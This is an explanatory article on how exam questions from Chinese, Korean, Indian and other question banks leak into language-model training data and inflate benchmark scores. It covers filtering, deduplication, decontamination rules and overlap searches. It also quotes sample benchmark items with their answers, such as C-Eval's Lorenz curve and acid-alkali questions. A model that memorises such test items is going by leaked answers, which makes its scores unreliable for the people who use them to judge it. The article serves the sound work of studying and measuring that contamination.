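# Non-English Exam Question Banks and the Contamination of Multilingual Benchmarks

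## What are exam question banks, and what counts as contamination?

An exam question bank is a large collection of exam questions and answers kept by a website, publisher, school, exam body or data seller, usually for people preparing for a test. In recent years, researchers have also used these questions to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tests measure knowledge and reasoning in Chinese, Korean, Hindi and dozens of other languages. A set of exam questions used this way is an exam-based benchmark.

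A model may have been trained on the questions, though, because the same exams circulate online and models learn mostly from online text. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, or close versions of them, in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Nobody can tell from the scores which student saw the key. Models are harder still to judge because outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data.

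### How a model learns and how a benchmark scores it

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the web. At each position in the text, the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. If the corpus includes an exam page with its answer key, the same adjustment makes the correct answers slightly more probable after their questions.

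Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen material. For Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public, these included example responses to imitate, pairs of better and worse responses, and tasks that earn a reward for success. Test questions can also enter the training data at this stage. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the reward-based set. Olmo's developers had reported ZebraLogic scores, and have since fixed the error.

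*C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) includes a college economics question as a sample from its Chinese benchmark. The question concerns the Lorenz curve, a graph of how income is spread over a population, and the Gini coefficient, a single number for inequality. The task is to say what follows if the curve bulges further towards the horizontal axis.

- A. The Gini coefficient is larger and income more unequal.
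- B. The Gini coefficient is larger and income more equal.
- C. The Gini coefficient is smaller and income more unequal.
- D. The Gini coefficient is smaller and income more equal.

The answer is A. (A candidate who knows only that a larger coefficient means more inequality can strike out B and C without thinking about the curve at all.)

If the tester can read the model's probabilities, the tester can compute how probable the model makes each option as a continuation of the question. For a question $x$ and an answer $a$ made up of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$, that is

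$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

and the option with the highest value counts as the model's choice. Verma, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *MILU*, scored open models on Indian exams this way. Several commercial models do not expose these probabilities, and comparing them can also favour an option for its length or for how the model splits it into tokens. For both reasons Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, simply asked every model for an answer letter, at the price, as they concede, of partly testing whether the model follows instructions. The score under either method is the share of questions answered correctly, and blind guessing among four options gets 25%. The best model in their tests, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 79.7% across 91 languages.

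Score inflation is the part of such a score that is due to contamination. Suppose a model would answer a share $p$ of the questions correctly on its own, and has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of them, spread at random. It then scores $p + c(1-p)$. For example, a model that would score 60% on its own but has memorised a fifth of the answers scores 68%. Inflation is smaller if the model was trained on a question without retaining the answer. It can be larger, since training on some questions may help with others.

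### Why benchmark builders use exams

An easy way to test a model in Korean is to translate an English benchmark, and many developers do this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Son, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *KMMLU*, object that machine translation leaves typos and unnatural Korean, and that the questions still assume knowledge of American law or English slang. Questions from Korean exams cover Korean rules instead, such as how far an apartment block must stand from the road. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, similarly note that people who ask the same legal question in Russian and in Greek probably live under different laws. One benchmark may not be enough even for places that share a language. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding*, built a separate one for Taiwan, where the script and the meanings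 of some common words differ from those in mainland China.

Exam questions also come with most of the work of building a benchmark already done. The Indian portals that Verma and colleagues scraped publish past papers in several languages, typically tag the questions by topic, and have subject experts check the answers. The Korean project best shows how much labour this saves. Son and colleagues collected 371,002 questions by automatic crawling. They thought experts would ideally write the worked explanations for just 225 sample questions, but they could not afford this, so they had language models draft the explanations and people revise them.

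Exams also let researchers compare models with people. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses official exams because they set recognised standards for human ability; about 12 million students a year sit the gaokao, China's college entrance exam. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes the open-ended questions too, with two teachers marking each answer. For Korea, Son and colleagues had real candidates' results for about 90% of the exams they used, and the candidates' average accuracy was 62.6%.

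The table lists the main benchmarks of this type, including CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark by Li and colleagues (2023) that adds everyday subjects to the exam material.

| Benchmark | Language | Questions | Year | Source of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Chinese | 13,948 | 2023 | Mock exams and small local exams; some university past papers; about 2,000 licensed from a question bank |
| CMMLU | Chinese | about 11,500 | 2023 | Exams, plus subjects such as food culture and driving rules |
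| AGIEval | Chinese, English | 8,062 | 2023 | Official entrance, law and civil service exams; maths competitions |
| GAOKAO-Bench | Chinese | 2,811 | 2023 | National gaokao papers, 2010–2022 |
| KMMLU | Korean | 35,030 | 2024 | Licence tests, a public service test, the college entrance test |
| TMLU | Taiwanese Mandarin | 2,981 | 2024 | School and university entrance exams, state professional exams, driving theory |
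| MILU | 10 Indian languages, English | 79,617 | 2024 | Portals with papers from over 1,500 exams; a quarter translated from English |
| INCLUDE | 44 languages | 197,243 | 2024 | Local exams from 52 countries; 39.8% from earlier benchmarks |
| INCLUDE-2.0 | 91 languages | over 220,000 | 2026 | Exams and licences from 86 countries; about 22% from earlier benchmarks |

### Degrees of contamination

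Researchers define contamination in subtly different ways, as *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) notes, and the differences matter for exams. If a corpus contains the Lorenz curve question and its four options but no key, that is question-only contamination. If it also contains the answer, A, that is question-and-answer contamination. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) ranks exposure to the question with its answer as the most severe level, though comparatively easy to detect. It ranks exposure to the question alone one level lower, on the view that this still shapes how the model handles the patterns in the data.

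The corpus might instead contain a reworded copy, perhaps an English version from a revision guide. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) separates exact duplicates from test items that reappear after a transformation such as rephrasing. Angulo and colleagues treat both as direct contamination because the item itself has reached the corpus, whether verbatim, partly paraphrased, translated or reformatted. A good reason to count rewordings is an experiment they cite by Yang and colleagues (2023), in which a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test items. Yang and colleagues also counted translation as contamination, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025). Only experiments can show whether translated exposure, meaning training on a question in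 one language and testing in another, raises scores as much as a rewording within one language.

Researchers differ on how to classify questions that are merely similar to a test item. One of C-Eval's chemistry items asks in what ratio to mix an acid of pH 2 with an alkali of pH 13 to get a pH of 11 (the answer is 9 to 1). Another exam paper might have the same problem with different numbers. Spiesberger and colleagues would call that a semantic duplicate, because they count any training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In Angulo and colleagues' scheme, it seems closer to a new item on an old template, which they class as distributional contamination, separate from leaks of the item itself. Such near-repeats are common in exam papers. Son and colleagues removed 34% of their Korean collection when cleaning it, partly because so many questions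 recurred from one exam season to the next.

### Is practice cheating?

Students are free to prepare from past exam papers, so it may seem odd to object when a model does the same. KMMLU even provides 208,522 additional questions from the same exams and describes them as suitable for training models.

A student who has worked through ten years of past papers normally sits a new one, but an exam-based benchmark takes its questions from the past papers, so a model that trained on them faces the same items again. Recalling old answers helps a student only when examiners reuse questions, as some do, judging by the Korean collection. A benchmark is also supposed to support a wider claim than an exam pass, for example that a model understands Korean law well enough to be useful to Koreans. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination when it lets a model reach the score without using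 the ability that the score is supposed to show. On that view, practice on similar questions may undermine the claim that a model knows the field without undermining the claim that it would pass the licence exam.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form, to see whether the benefit would extend to other items. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on the items it had trained on and on those it had not, and reworded copies worked about as well as exact ones. On TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed flat. Training on the texts in Olmo's corpus that most resembled MuSR items without duplicating any of them did not help either. The model had apparently learned something about MuSR that was of little use elsewhere, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization.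 The TrueDetective result is weak support for this, since Olmo 3 scored 28% there against about 24% for guessing, and the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. None of the benchmarks came from non-English school or licensing exams.

An older paper, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, similarly reports that training GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, on data from the same domain often helped as much as training it on the test data itself. If practice and leakage can raise a score by similar amounts, the size of a gain is weak evidence of which one caused it.

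Angulo and colleagues propose that testers decide in advance on changes that leave the task intact, such as new names, different numbers or an added irrelevant clause, and report scores on both the original and changed versions. This suits the acid-and-alkali problem. A question about when a law came into force is harder to change in this way, and exam-based benchmarks test a lot of this kind of factual knowledge.

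### Why the contamination is hidden

When researchers write a benchmark's questions themselves, the questions first appear in the benchmark's own files, so a developer can prevent the most obvious leak by keeping those files out of training. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends encrypting the files before putting them online, to make them easier to exclude.

Before an exam question enters a benchmark, candidates have sat the exam and websites have copied it. The benchmark's builders then collect one of those copies. If a developer deletes the benchmark from the training data, the other copies remain on pages that mention no benchmark, so the contamination is hidden. It also fits awkwardly into the existing categories. Angulo and colleagues separate direct leaks from cases where only the source material was public by asking whether withholding the benchmark would have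 prevented the exposure. Withholding it would not have prevented exposure to a past exam paper, which points to the second category, but the model still saw the test item itself, as it would in a direct leak.

Huang and colleagues expected web crawls to pick up the gaokao and other national exams, so they built C-Eval mainly from mock exams and the tests of individual schools, mostly in PDF and Word files. They also kept the answers to its 12,342 test questions private. This prevents anyone from training on C-Eval's own answer key, but the answers are already public for any mock exam that a school posted with solutions. Zhang and colleagues used official gaokao papers. They thought it plausible that training corpora include these papers, and planned to add each year's new exam to their benchmark.

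Benchmark builders also edit the questions they collect. Huang and colleagues rewrote formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code, and randomly dropped wrong options from questions with more than four options. A search for the benchmark's exact wording can therefore miss the original page. Some benchmarks also reuse questions from earlier ones. INCLUDE took 78,637 of its items from earlier benchmarks, including CMMLU. Romanou and colleagues describe about 78% of INCLUDE-2.0 as new unpublished data, meaning that it isn't in existing public benchmarks, but the exams may already have been online.

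The clearest example comes from Taiwan. Chen and colleagues investigated TMMLU-plus, an earlier benchmark whose creators had not disclosed the source of its questions, and found most of the questions on a single exam website. Content from that website was also in mC4, a collection of web text widely used for pretraining. Chen and colleagues did not count how many of the questions were in mC4, so their finding shows how the questions could have entered training data, but not how many did. A developer who trained on mC4 after removing every file named TMMLU-plus might still have trained on its questions.

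## How do exam questions and their answers get into training data?

An exam question starts out without its answer, because candidates must not see the key. Suppose the acid-and-alkali question, where the right ratio is 9 to 1, first appeared in an official exam. The exam body later puts the paper online, often as a PDF, and gives the key separately, in a table at the end or in another file.

The Korean government publishes its professional licensing exams as PDFs. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a successor to KMMLU largely from these files. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the pages into text, but it performed poorly on tables and low-resolution scans, so people had to check the results. Answer keys are usually tables, so automatic conversion may well damage them more than any other part of an exam. In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) collected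 about 68,000 Korean exam items for a test of models that can read images. Five annotators compared the questions, options and answer keys with the originals.

### Copies with the answer attached

Exam-preparation sites usually put the question and the answer on the same page. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes an Indian site that has a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. The site's pages are in DCLM, a web corpus used to train the open model OLMo 2. Explanations are easy to find elsewhere too. Chen and colleagues got 56% of the explanations for the sample questions in their Taiwanese benchmark from a textbook website, and another 26% from question-and-answer sites and forums.

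People who copy exams also make mistakes. KMMLU's questions come from a site where users upload exams. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for faults, and it flagged 7.66% of the test questions. In some of these, the text of the question gave away the answer.

The position of the answer affects how much a model can learn from it. On a preparation page, the answer comes straight after the question and its options. In a PDF with the key on the last page, the answer appears only as "37. B", and the model has to connect it with a question many pages earlier. The question and answer may not be in the same training sequence, since developers cut text into sequences of a fixed length. The six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, were pretrained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. A corpus that contains the whole PDF has question-and-answer contamination by definition,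 but the effect on the model could be closer to that of question-only contamination.

### From web page to corpus

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *WanJuan*, He, Jin and colleagues (2023) describe how they built a large open corpus of Chinese and English from such pages. They extracted the text, sorted it by language, and deleted documents that looked irregular or too short. A document had to have at least three sentences and at least three paragraphs of more than 200 words. A page with one question and four options would fail this test, and so would most pages with a short explanation added. Strict rules like these keep out much exam text, with or without answers. Other developers use looser rules, judging by the Indian site in OLMo 2's training data.

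Next comes the removal of duplicates. He and colleagues deleted content with a similarity above 0.8, using MinHash, a fast way to estimate

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short word sequences in two documents. Say the bare question has 100 such sequences. A copy that adds only "Answer: B" might have 103, so the similarity is 0.97 and one of the two goes. Whether the answer survives depends on which copy the program happens to keep. A copy with an explanation as long as the question has 200 sequences, so its similarity to the bare question is 0.5 and both stay. A full paper with 30 questions of this size also stays, at about 0.03. The same question can therefore reach a model several times, in different surroundings, from a corpus that its developers have cleaned of duplicates.

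Chen and colleagues followed C-Eval in preferring PDF and Word files because they thought text in a downloadable file was less likely to end up in a training corpus than text on a web page. Lee and colleagues expect their use of PDFs to reduce contamination for the same reason. This protection has probably weakened. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, describes an in-house system that extracts text from PDFs for pretraining, using a vision model specialised in Korean. The report does not list exam papers among those PDFs, but the PDF format would no longer keep them out.

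### Do quality filters favour exams?

Developers usually also run a quality filter, a small model that scores every document, and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Gaperon's developers tested how four such filters treat exam-style text by mixing 35 questions from three English benchmarks into 99,965 ordinary web documents. Each question was a separate document that included its options and solution. The filter behind DCLM ranked every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. If leaked questions all rank in the top 5% of a corpus and a developer keeps only that part, the questions become 20 times as common in the remaining data.

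The filters probably rank exam questions highly because of the examples they were trained on. The DCLM filter learned to separate ordinary web text from two kinds of good example: instructions with model-written responses, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A solved exam question looks a lot like both. FineWeb-Edu's filter, which also ranked the benchmark questions highly, learned from ratings of how useful a page would be in teaching. The Gaperon team's own filter learned from ratings of general quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and did not raise the questions' ranking much. The team ran the test to explain why they had found 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training data but only 1% in the training data of its predecessor, which used a different filter. The two corpora also differ in other ways, so the filter may be only part of the reason.

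All 35 questions were in English, and a real exam page also has menus and advertisements. Still, there is some reason to expect the same in other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends the FineWeb-Edu filter to 20 more languages, and the filter improved the models trained on the data it selected, even when all its own training examples were in English.

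According to *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025), the filter behind FineWeb2-HQ, a widely used multilingual corpus, learned from examples of good text that included MMLU and Include-Base-44, a part of the INCLUDE exam benchmark. The language model does not train on those questions, but the filter learns to pick web pages that resemble them, and few pages resemble them more than pages of exam questions do. K2-Horizon's developers used FineWeb2-HQ for twelve languages, including Chinese, Indonesian and Persian. *DAiSy* (2026) uses half of INCLUDE's test questions in six languages as part of its target for choosing pretraining text.

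In smaller languages, filtering can also lead to repetition. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that the top 10% of Arabic pages did not contain enough text for the planned training, so the researchers repeated those pages ten times, including any that contained exam questions.

On the other hand, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that these filters work mainly by removing bad pages. The highest-scoring pages were not always the closest to the benchmarks, even for filters trained on benchmark questions. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a document in Wikipedia's style can raise its score, and exam questions do not read like Wikipedia. Common filters seem fairly likely to favour exam text in English. It is a plausible guess that they also do so in Chinese, Korean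 or Hindi, and someone could check by hiding exam questions in those languages among ordinary web pages.

### Exams that developers add on purpose

Some developers collect exams deliberately rather than relying on web crawls to include them. The WanJuan dataset has a separate section of Chinese exams, with about 4 million documents, or 0.6% of the documents in its text portion. The section is 4.3 GB, so the average document is about a kilobyte, or roughly 350 Chinese characters. This suggests that the documents are more likely single questions than whole exams. The sample in the paper is a true-or-false question about whether all living things consist of cells. It has no answer, and it doesn't show how many of the other documents include answers. WanJuan was part of the training data for InternLM, a Chinese language model.

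The Mandarin part of *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of training text of the kind a child might encounter, includes the gaokao questions that Zhang and colleagues published as a benchmark, along with two other exam-style test sets. It includes them because such sets tend to have good documentation and open licences. Benchmark builders also clean the exam questions, which makes them attractive as training data.

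The best-documented case is in mathematics. NuminaMath is an open training set of roughly 860,000 problems with solutions. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest part, cn_k12, has 276,554 problems from Chinese school exams, nearly a third of the total. *HS-STaR* (2025) puts the second version at about 900,000 problems and also lists Chinese high school exercises among its sources.

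*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) describes how NuminaMath's creators built the dataset. They collected exam PDFs and forum pages, converted them to text, and split the text into problem-solution pairs, so an answer that was pages away from its question in the PDF now comes directly after it. They then translated the pairs into English and rewrote each solution as step-by-step reasoning with a standard final answer.

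Albalak and colleagues selected problems from NuminaMath and other open sets for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches the key. The answer is therefore part of the training data even though it is never in the model's input. Multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to this training because the model can earn the reward by guessing. The filters found 96,804 multiple-choice questions in cn_k12, and 63,609 problems from that set remained after all the checks.

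The team then rewrote 47,010 multiple-choice questions from all their sources as open questions. cn_k12 supplied 83% of the multiple-choice questions that the filters found, so most of the rewritten questions probably come from Chinese exams. Yet a language check found only 101 problems that were not in English. A filter that removed Chinese text would therefore have missed almost all the Chinese exam questions.

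### One question, many training examples

The same steps would turn the acid-and-alkali question into many examples. One is an English translation, and another leaves out the four options. A stronger model can then write several solutions that all end in 9 to 1, and each can be a separate fine-tuning example. The process can be repeated with a different pH in the question.

Developers of maths models do much of this routinely. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) started from a pool of 2.87 million open questions and kept problems for which several solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer. For *Light-R1* (2025), developers sent about 76,000 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and kept only the solutions that reached the known answer, leaving more than 70,000 examples. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), NuminaMath already includes problems that a model made from older ones, though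 the older ones came from competitions and from MATH, an English set.

Exam questions can also get into pretraining data through text written by models. K2-Horizon's developers had a model write about 6 million questions, starting from ones that people had asked on Quora or typed into a search engine. For each question, they retrieved related documents from the corpus and had a model write new texts based on them, producing 1.1 billion documents in total, or about 180 per question. The 6 million questions were not exam questions, but the retrieved documents could include exam pages. When the developers later searched all their data for benchmark questions, they found matches in 0.017% of these model-written documents, the second-highest rate in their data. The highest rate, 0.026%, was in a set of instructions and worked responses.

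Synthetic text can also carry exam questions from one language to another. The K2-Horizon corpus includes question-and-answer pairs that a model generated from English web pages and that were then translated into nine languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. If one of those pages discussed an exam question, a Chinese version of the question could enter the corpus even if no Chinese website had ever published it. *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) lists translated pairs from the same collection among the training data for a Korean model.

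### Question banks for sale

Developers can buy exam questions instead of scraping exam sites. DataOcean AI's catalogue lists *K12 (Primary/Junior/Senior High) Testing Questions Across all Subjects*, a set of 12 million Chinese school problems, each with an answer and a step-by-step solution. It is more than 40 times the size of cn_k12. The catalogue also lists *K12, University, and Graduate-Level Professional Subject Q&A Corpus*, which adds 500,000 Chinese questions from university courses such as business, law and medicine, and 200,000 in mathematics, computing and the natural sciences. Nexdata's *Unsupervised Text Data*, on sale from $5,000, is a far larger body of pretraining text that includes test questions and textbooks.

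Appen's *Chinese multidisciplinary test questions corpus* offers 319,970 items for training language models, but its figures for the eight subjects add up to only 270,000. Listings like this are good evidence that exam questions are for sale, but they provide little evidence of whether the questions are accurate or the seller has the rights to them. There are also free collections, such as Ji's *phy-10k*, which contains tens of thousands of Chinese physics questions from educational websites, each stored with its answer.

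Published accounts of training a model on material from an exam-preparation company are rarer. In *Shaping Explanations* (2025), a company supplied textbooks for a model meant to help with Italy's medical school entrance exam. The researchers trained the model further on these books, then fine-tuned it on questions with answers and explanations. Exam authorities may also become a source. 上海市教育考试院 (2026), which runs Shanghai's education exams, budgeted 1 million yuan for a data platform and research on a language model specialised in exams. It presumably holds the original questions and answer keys, but the project's title and budget do not show that any model will train on them.

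### What is known about particular models

Reports on recent models rarely mention exams by name. The Motif report lists an "in-house Korean corpus" and a synthetic question-and-answer set, either of which could contain exam material. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small maths model whose pretraining mixture is 46% problems with solutions, some written by people and some synthetic. Developers used to save this sort of material for fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that the maths problems for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning came only from competitions held before 2023.

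WanJuan and NuminaMath are directly documented as containing exam questions, and InternLM is documented as having trained on such a corpus. For closed models, the evidence is indirect. Their developers very likely trained on some exam pages, since they collect text from the same web. It is less certain that they bought question banks, because the sellers' catalogues don't list buyers.

### What developers take out again

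Most developers who report on their data describe some effort to remove test questions. They usually delete any training text that shares a run of consecutive words or tokens with a benchmark, though their rules differ considerably. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applied this method to maths pages from Common Crawl, and *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) applied it to both pretraining and fine-tuning data. *FLUX* (2026) applied it to a mostly general web corpus, and *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) to synthetic textbooks that its developers checked in both Chinese and English.

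| Report | What counts as a match | Tests checked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 10 words in a row | Its evaluation benchmarks |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 13 words in a row | Pretraining: sets such as GSM8K and MATH. Later stages: all reported tests, including gaokao questions in English |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 words in a row | Evaluation questions and their solutions |
| Light-R1 | 32 words in a row, or the same question with digits ignored | Two years of the US competition AIME, MATH-500, and GPQA, a science test |
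| FLUX | Exact or nearly exact text | Nine English benchmarks |
| Beyond Rephrasing | 13 English words or 26 Chinese characters in a row | Benchmark test sets |
| K2-Horizon | A shared run of 8 tokens, then an overlap score of at least 0.85 | The 18 benchmarks with reported results |

The amounts removed differ even more. DeepSeek-R1's developers removed about six million maths texts, while FLUX's developers found only 243 matching documents among 62 million. The numbers are not directly comparable, because a rule that deletes a text for ten shared words will also delete texts that share only stock phrases or standard formulas.

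Whether non-English exam questions stay in training data depends partly on which benchmarks a developer checks for. K2-Horizon's developers searched their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Those 18 test English and programming, and none comes from non-English exams, so this step would have left any Korean or Chinese exam pages in the corpus. Of the 197,149 matches they removed, 84.6% were with MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. MMLU draws heavily on exam-preparation questions, so removing matches for KMMLU or C-Eval might have caught many pages too, though MMLU is also larger and more widely copied than most tests.

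The method also misses paraphrased questions, as the K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-R1 reports and Beyond Rephrasing all acknowledge, and the K2-Horizon report adds that it misses translations. A Chinese exam question and its English version in cn_k12 may share only the numbers. Beyond Rephrasing calls its counts upper bounds on the true leakage because a partial match is enough to trigger a flag. That holds for verbatim copies but not for translations, since a corpus full of translated questions could produce no flags.

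Some developers have tried to close this gap. DeepMath-103K's developers compared questions by meaning and discarded likely paraphrases of test questions. Qwen's developers also removed training problems with nearly the same concepts or structure as test problems, including many from MATH's own training set. Albalak and colleagues compared their maths problems by meaning only to remove repeats within the collection. To remove test questions, they relied on exact matches with MATH and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. An English translation of a gaokao question could pass that check even if the model was later tested on the original in a Chinese benchmark.

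K2-Horizon also gives a document with only the question a lower score than one with both the question and the answer, so question-only documents are more likely to stay below the threshold. This prioritizes the most serious leaks, but some question-only contamination will remain.

Gaperon's developers removed no test questions from their training data. They knew they would be comparing their models with closed models and with open ones whose developers had done little cleaning, and they were not sure that cleaning their own data was in their interest.

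## How many benchmark questions are in public web text, and do models score higher on them?

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers usually search a public web corpus for the benchmark's questions instead. The questions they find form the contaminated subset, and the rest form the clean subset. If a model scores much higher on the contaminated subset, contamination may have inflated its overall score.

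### How overlap search works

Overlap search means looking for a benchmark's questions in a corpus by matching strings of words or characters. Researchers first normalise the text so that trivial differences don't hide a match. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a typical way of normalising text for an open pretraining corpus. Its developers converted all characters to a standard form, lowercased the text and deleted common English words such as "the". According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI removed every space and symbol when it checked the exams it had used to test GPT-4.

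The next step is to cut the text into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words, tokens or characters. A ten-word question has three 8-word runs: words 1 to 8, 2 to 9 and 3 to 10. MixtureVitae's developers used runs of 13 words and filtered out exam instructions, because "choose the correct answer" appears on many unrelated pages. Meta used runs of 8 tokens for its Llama 3 models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

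A program then looks up each run in the corpus, and the researchers decide how many have to match. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used strings of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last. If $S$ is the set of such strings in a question, they computed

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings in } S \text{ that occur in the corpus}}{|S|}$$

and counted the question as contaminated if $\eta$ was at least 80%. OpenAI's rule was looser. It drew three random 50-character strings from each question, and one match was enough.

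No single contamination threshold suits every benchmark. Meta set a separate one for each, but it could not reliably estimate the effect on MMLU-Pro scores because so many of the questions shared 8-token runs with the corpus. A question's matching runs may also come from several pages, none of which contains the question. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) includes a measure that does not add these separate matches together.

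Finally, researchers have to inspect the matches, because overlapping text does not always include the answer. *Latxa* (2024), a report on a Basque language model, found that some public service exam questions overlapped with the training data. These questions are full of the names of laws, plans and government offices, which also appear all over the public web, and the researchers found no leaked answers. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort their matches. In DCLM, the web corpus behind OLMo 2, 82.6% of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer exactly as in the benchmark, 10.9% appeared without an answer, and 1% were false alarms. In a single web crawl from early 2025, 30.2% appeared without an answer.

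Some reports give the share of documents that match a benchmark question rather than the share of questions that have a match, and the two can differ greatly. In *K2-Horizon*, nearly all the datasets with any matches had them in at most 0.01% of their documents. At that rate, a corpus of a billion documents could still contain every question in a benchmark several times.

### The same rule in Chinese, Korean and Hindi

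An n-gram length that works in English may not work in another language. The table shows what a program would count in each language's version of a simple exam question, "Which of the following is the capital of India?" The character counts exclude spaces and punctuation.

| Language | Question | Words between spaces | Characters | 8-word runs | 8-character runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Which of the following is the capital of India? | 9 | 38 | 2 | 31 |
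| Chinese | 下列哪个城市是印度的首都？ | 1 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Korean | 다음 중 인도의 수도는? | 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Hindi | निम्नलिखित में से भारत की राजधानी कौन सी है? | 9 | 35 | 2 | 28 |

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces treats the whole question as one word and has no 8-word run to search for. Developers can count characters instead. *Beyond Rephrasing*, for example, describes a search for 26 Chinese characters in a row. But that is more than twice the length of this question and of C-Eval's question about the Lorenz curve, which has 12 characters before its options. Questions this short can match only if the corpus also has the same options in the same order.

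Korean attaches grammatical endings to nouns and verbs, so each word carries more information. Eight Korean words might correspond to fifteen or more English ones, which makes an 8-word match less likely. Even a small rewording can also change the endings. For example, 수도는 is "capital" with a topic ending. If a website rewrites the question as 인도의 수도를 고르시오 ("choose the capital of India"), 수도는 becomes 수도를 and no longer matches, although the characters for "India's capital" are the same.

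In Hindi, the corresponding grammatical words usually stand alone. Six of the nine words in the question are of this kind, so an 8-word run contains fewer words specific to the question. Normalising can also make different words look identical. Unicode classes Hindi vowel signs as marks, not letters, so a program that keeps only letters and digits turns राजधानी ("capital") into रजधन.

These problems are worse for short questions. The median question in *ParamBench* (2025), a benchmark of 17,275 Hindi exam questions, is 95 characters long. Every 50-character string from a question of that length includes the middle characters, so a single typing error there would prevent all three of the strings that OpenAI's method draws from matching.

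### Nearly half of C-Eval's public questions

Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched for the questions of six benchmarks, including C-Eval. (This Li is not the CMMLU author.) They had no corpus on disk, and Common Crawl adds about 20 terabytes a month, too much for them to search in full, so they searched with Bing first.

They turned each question into a query by filling in the correct answer and leaving out the wrong options. The Lorenz curve question, for example, would become the statement that the further the curve bulges towards the horizontal axis, the larger the Gini coefficient and the more unequal the income. If Bing returned a page with this text, they checked whether Common Crawl's index listed the page's address, but they did not look at the copy Common Crawl had stored. The Bing searches cost about $900.

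Li and colleagues decided whether a page matched using METEOR, a measure developed for comparing translations. Its recall is roughly the share of the query's words that also occur in the other text, allowing for different word forms. They required a recall above 0.75, with a penalty for words in the wrong order, and compared the query only with passages up to twice its length. Unlike an exact search, this method tolerates small insertions and rewordings, but it may also accept a different question on the same template. For example, the acid-and-alkali question would keep nearly all its words if the pH were changed from 13 to 12.

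| Benchmark | Source of questions | Questions searched | Found | Found with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Chinese exams | 1,346 | 45.8% | 40.6% |
| MMLU | English exams and practice questions | 13,987 | 29.1% | 24.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | English school science tests | 1,172 | 28.7% | 24.1% |
| HellaSwag | Mainly the how-to website WikiHow | 10,042 | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | A database of everyday concepts | 1,221 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
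| WinoGrande | People who wrote the questions from scratch | 1,267 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Bing searches found 618 of the C-Eval questions online, 616 of them on pages that Common Crawl had indexed. For 547 of these, the page also had the answer. The other 69 are cases of question-only contamination.

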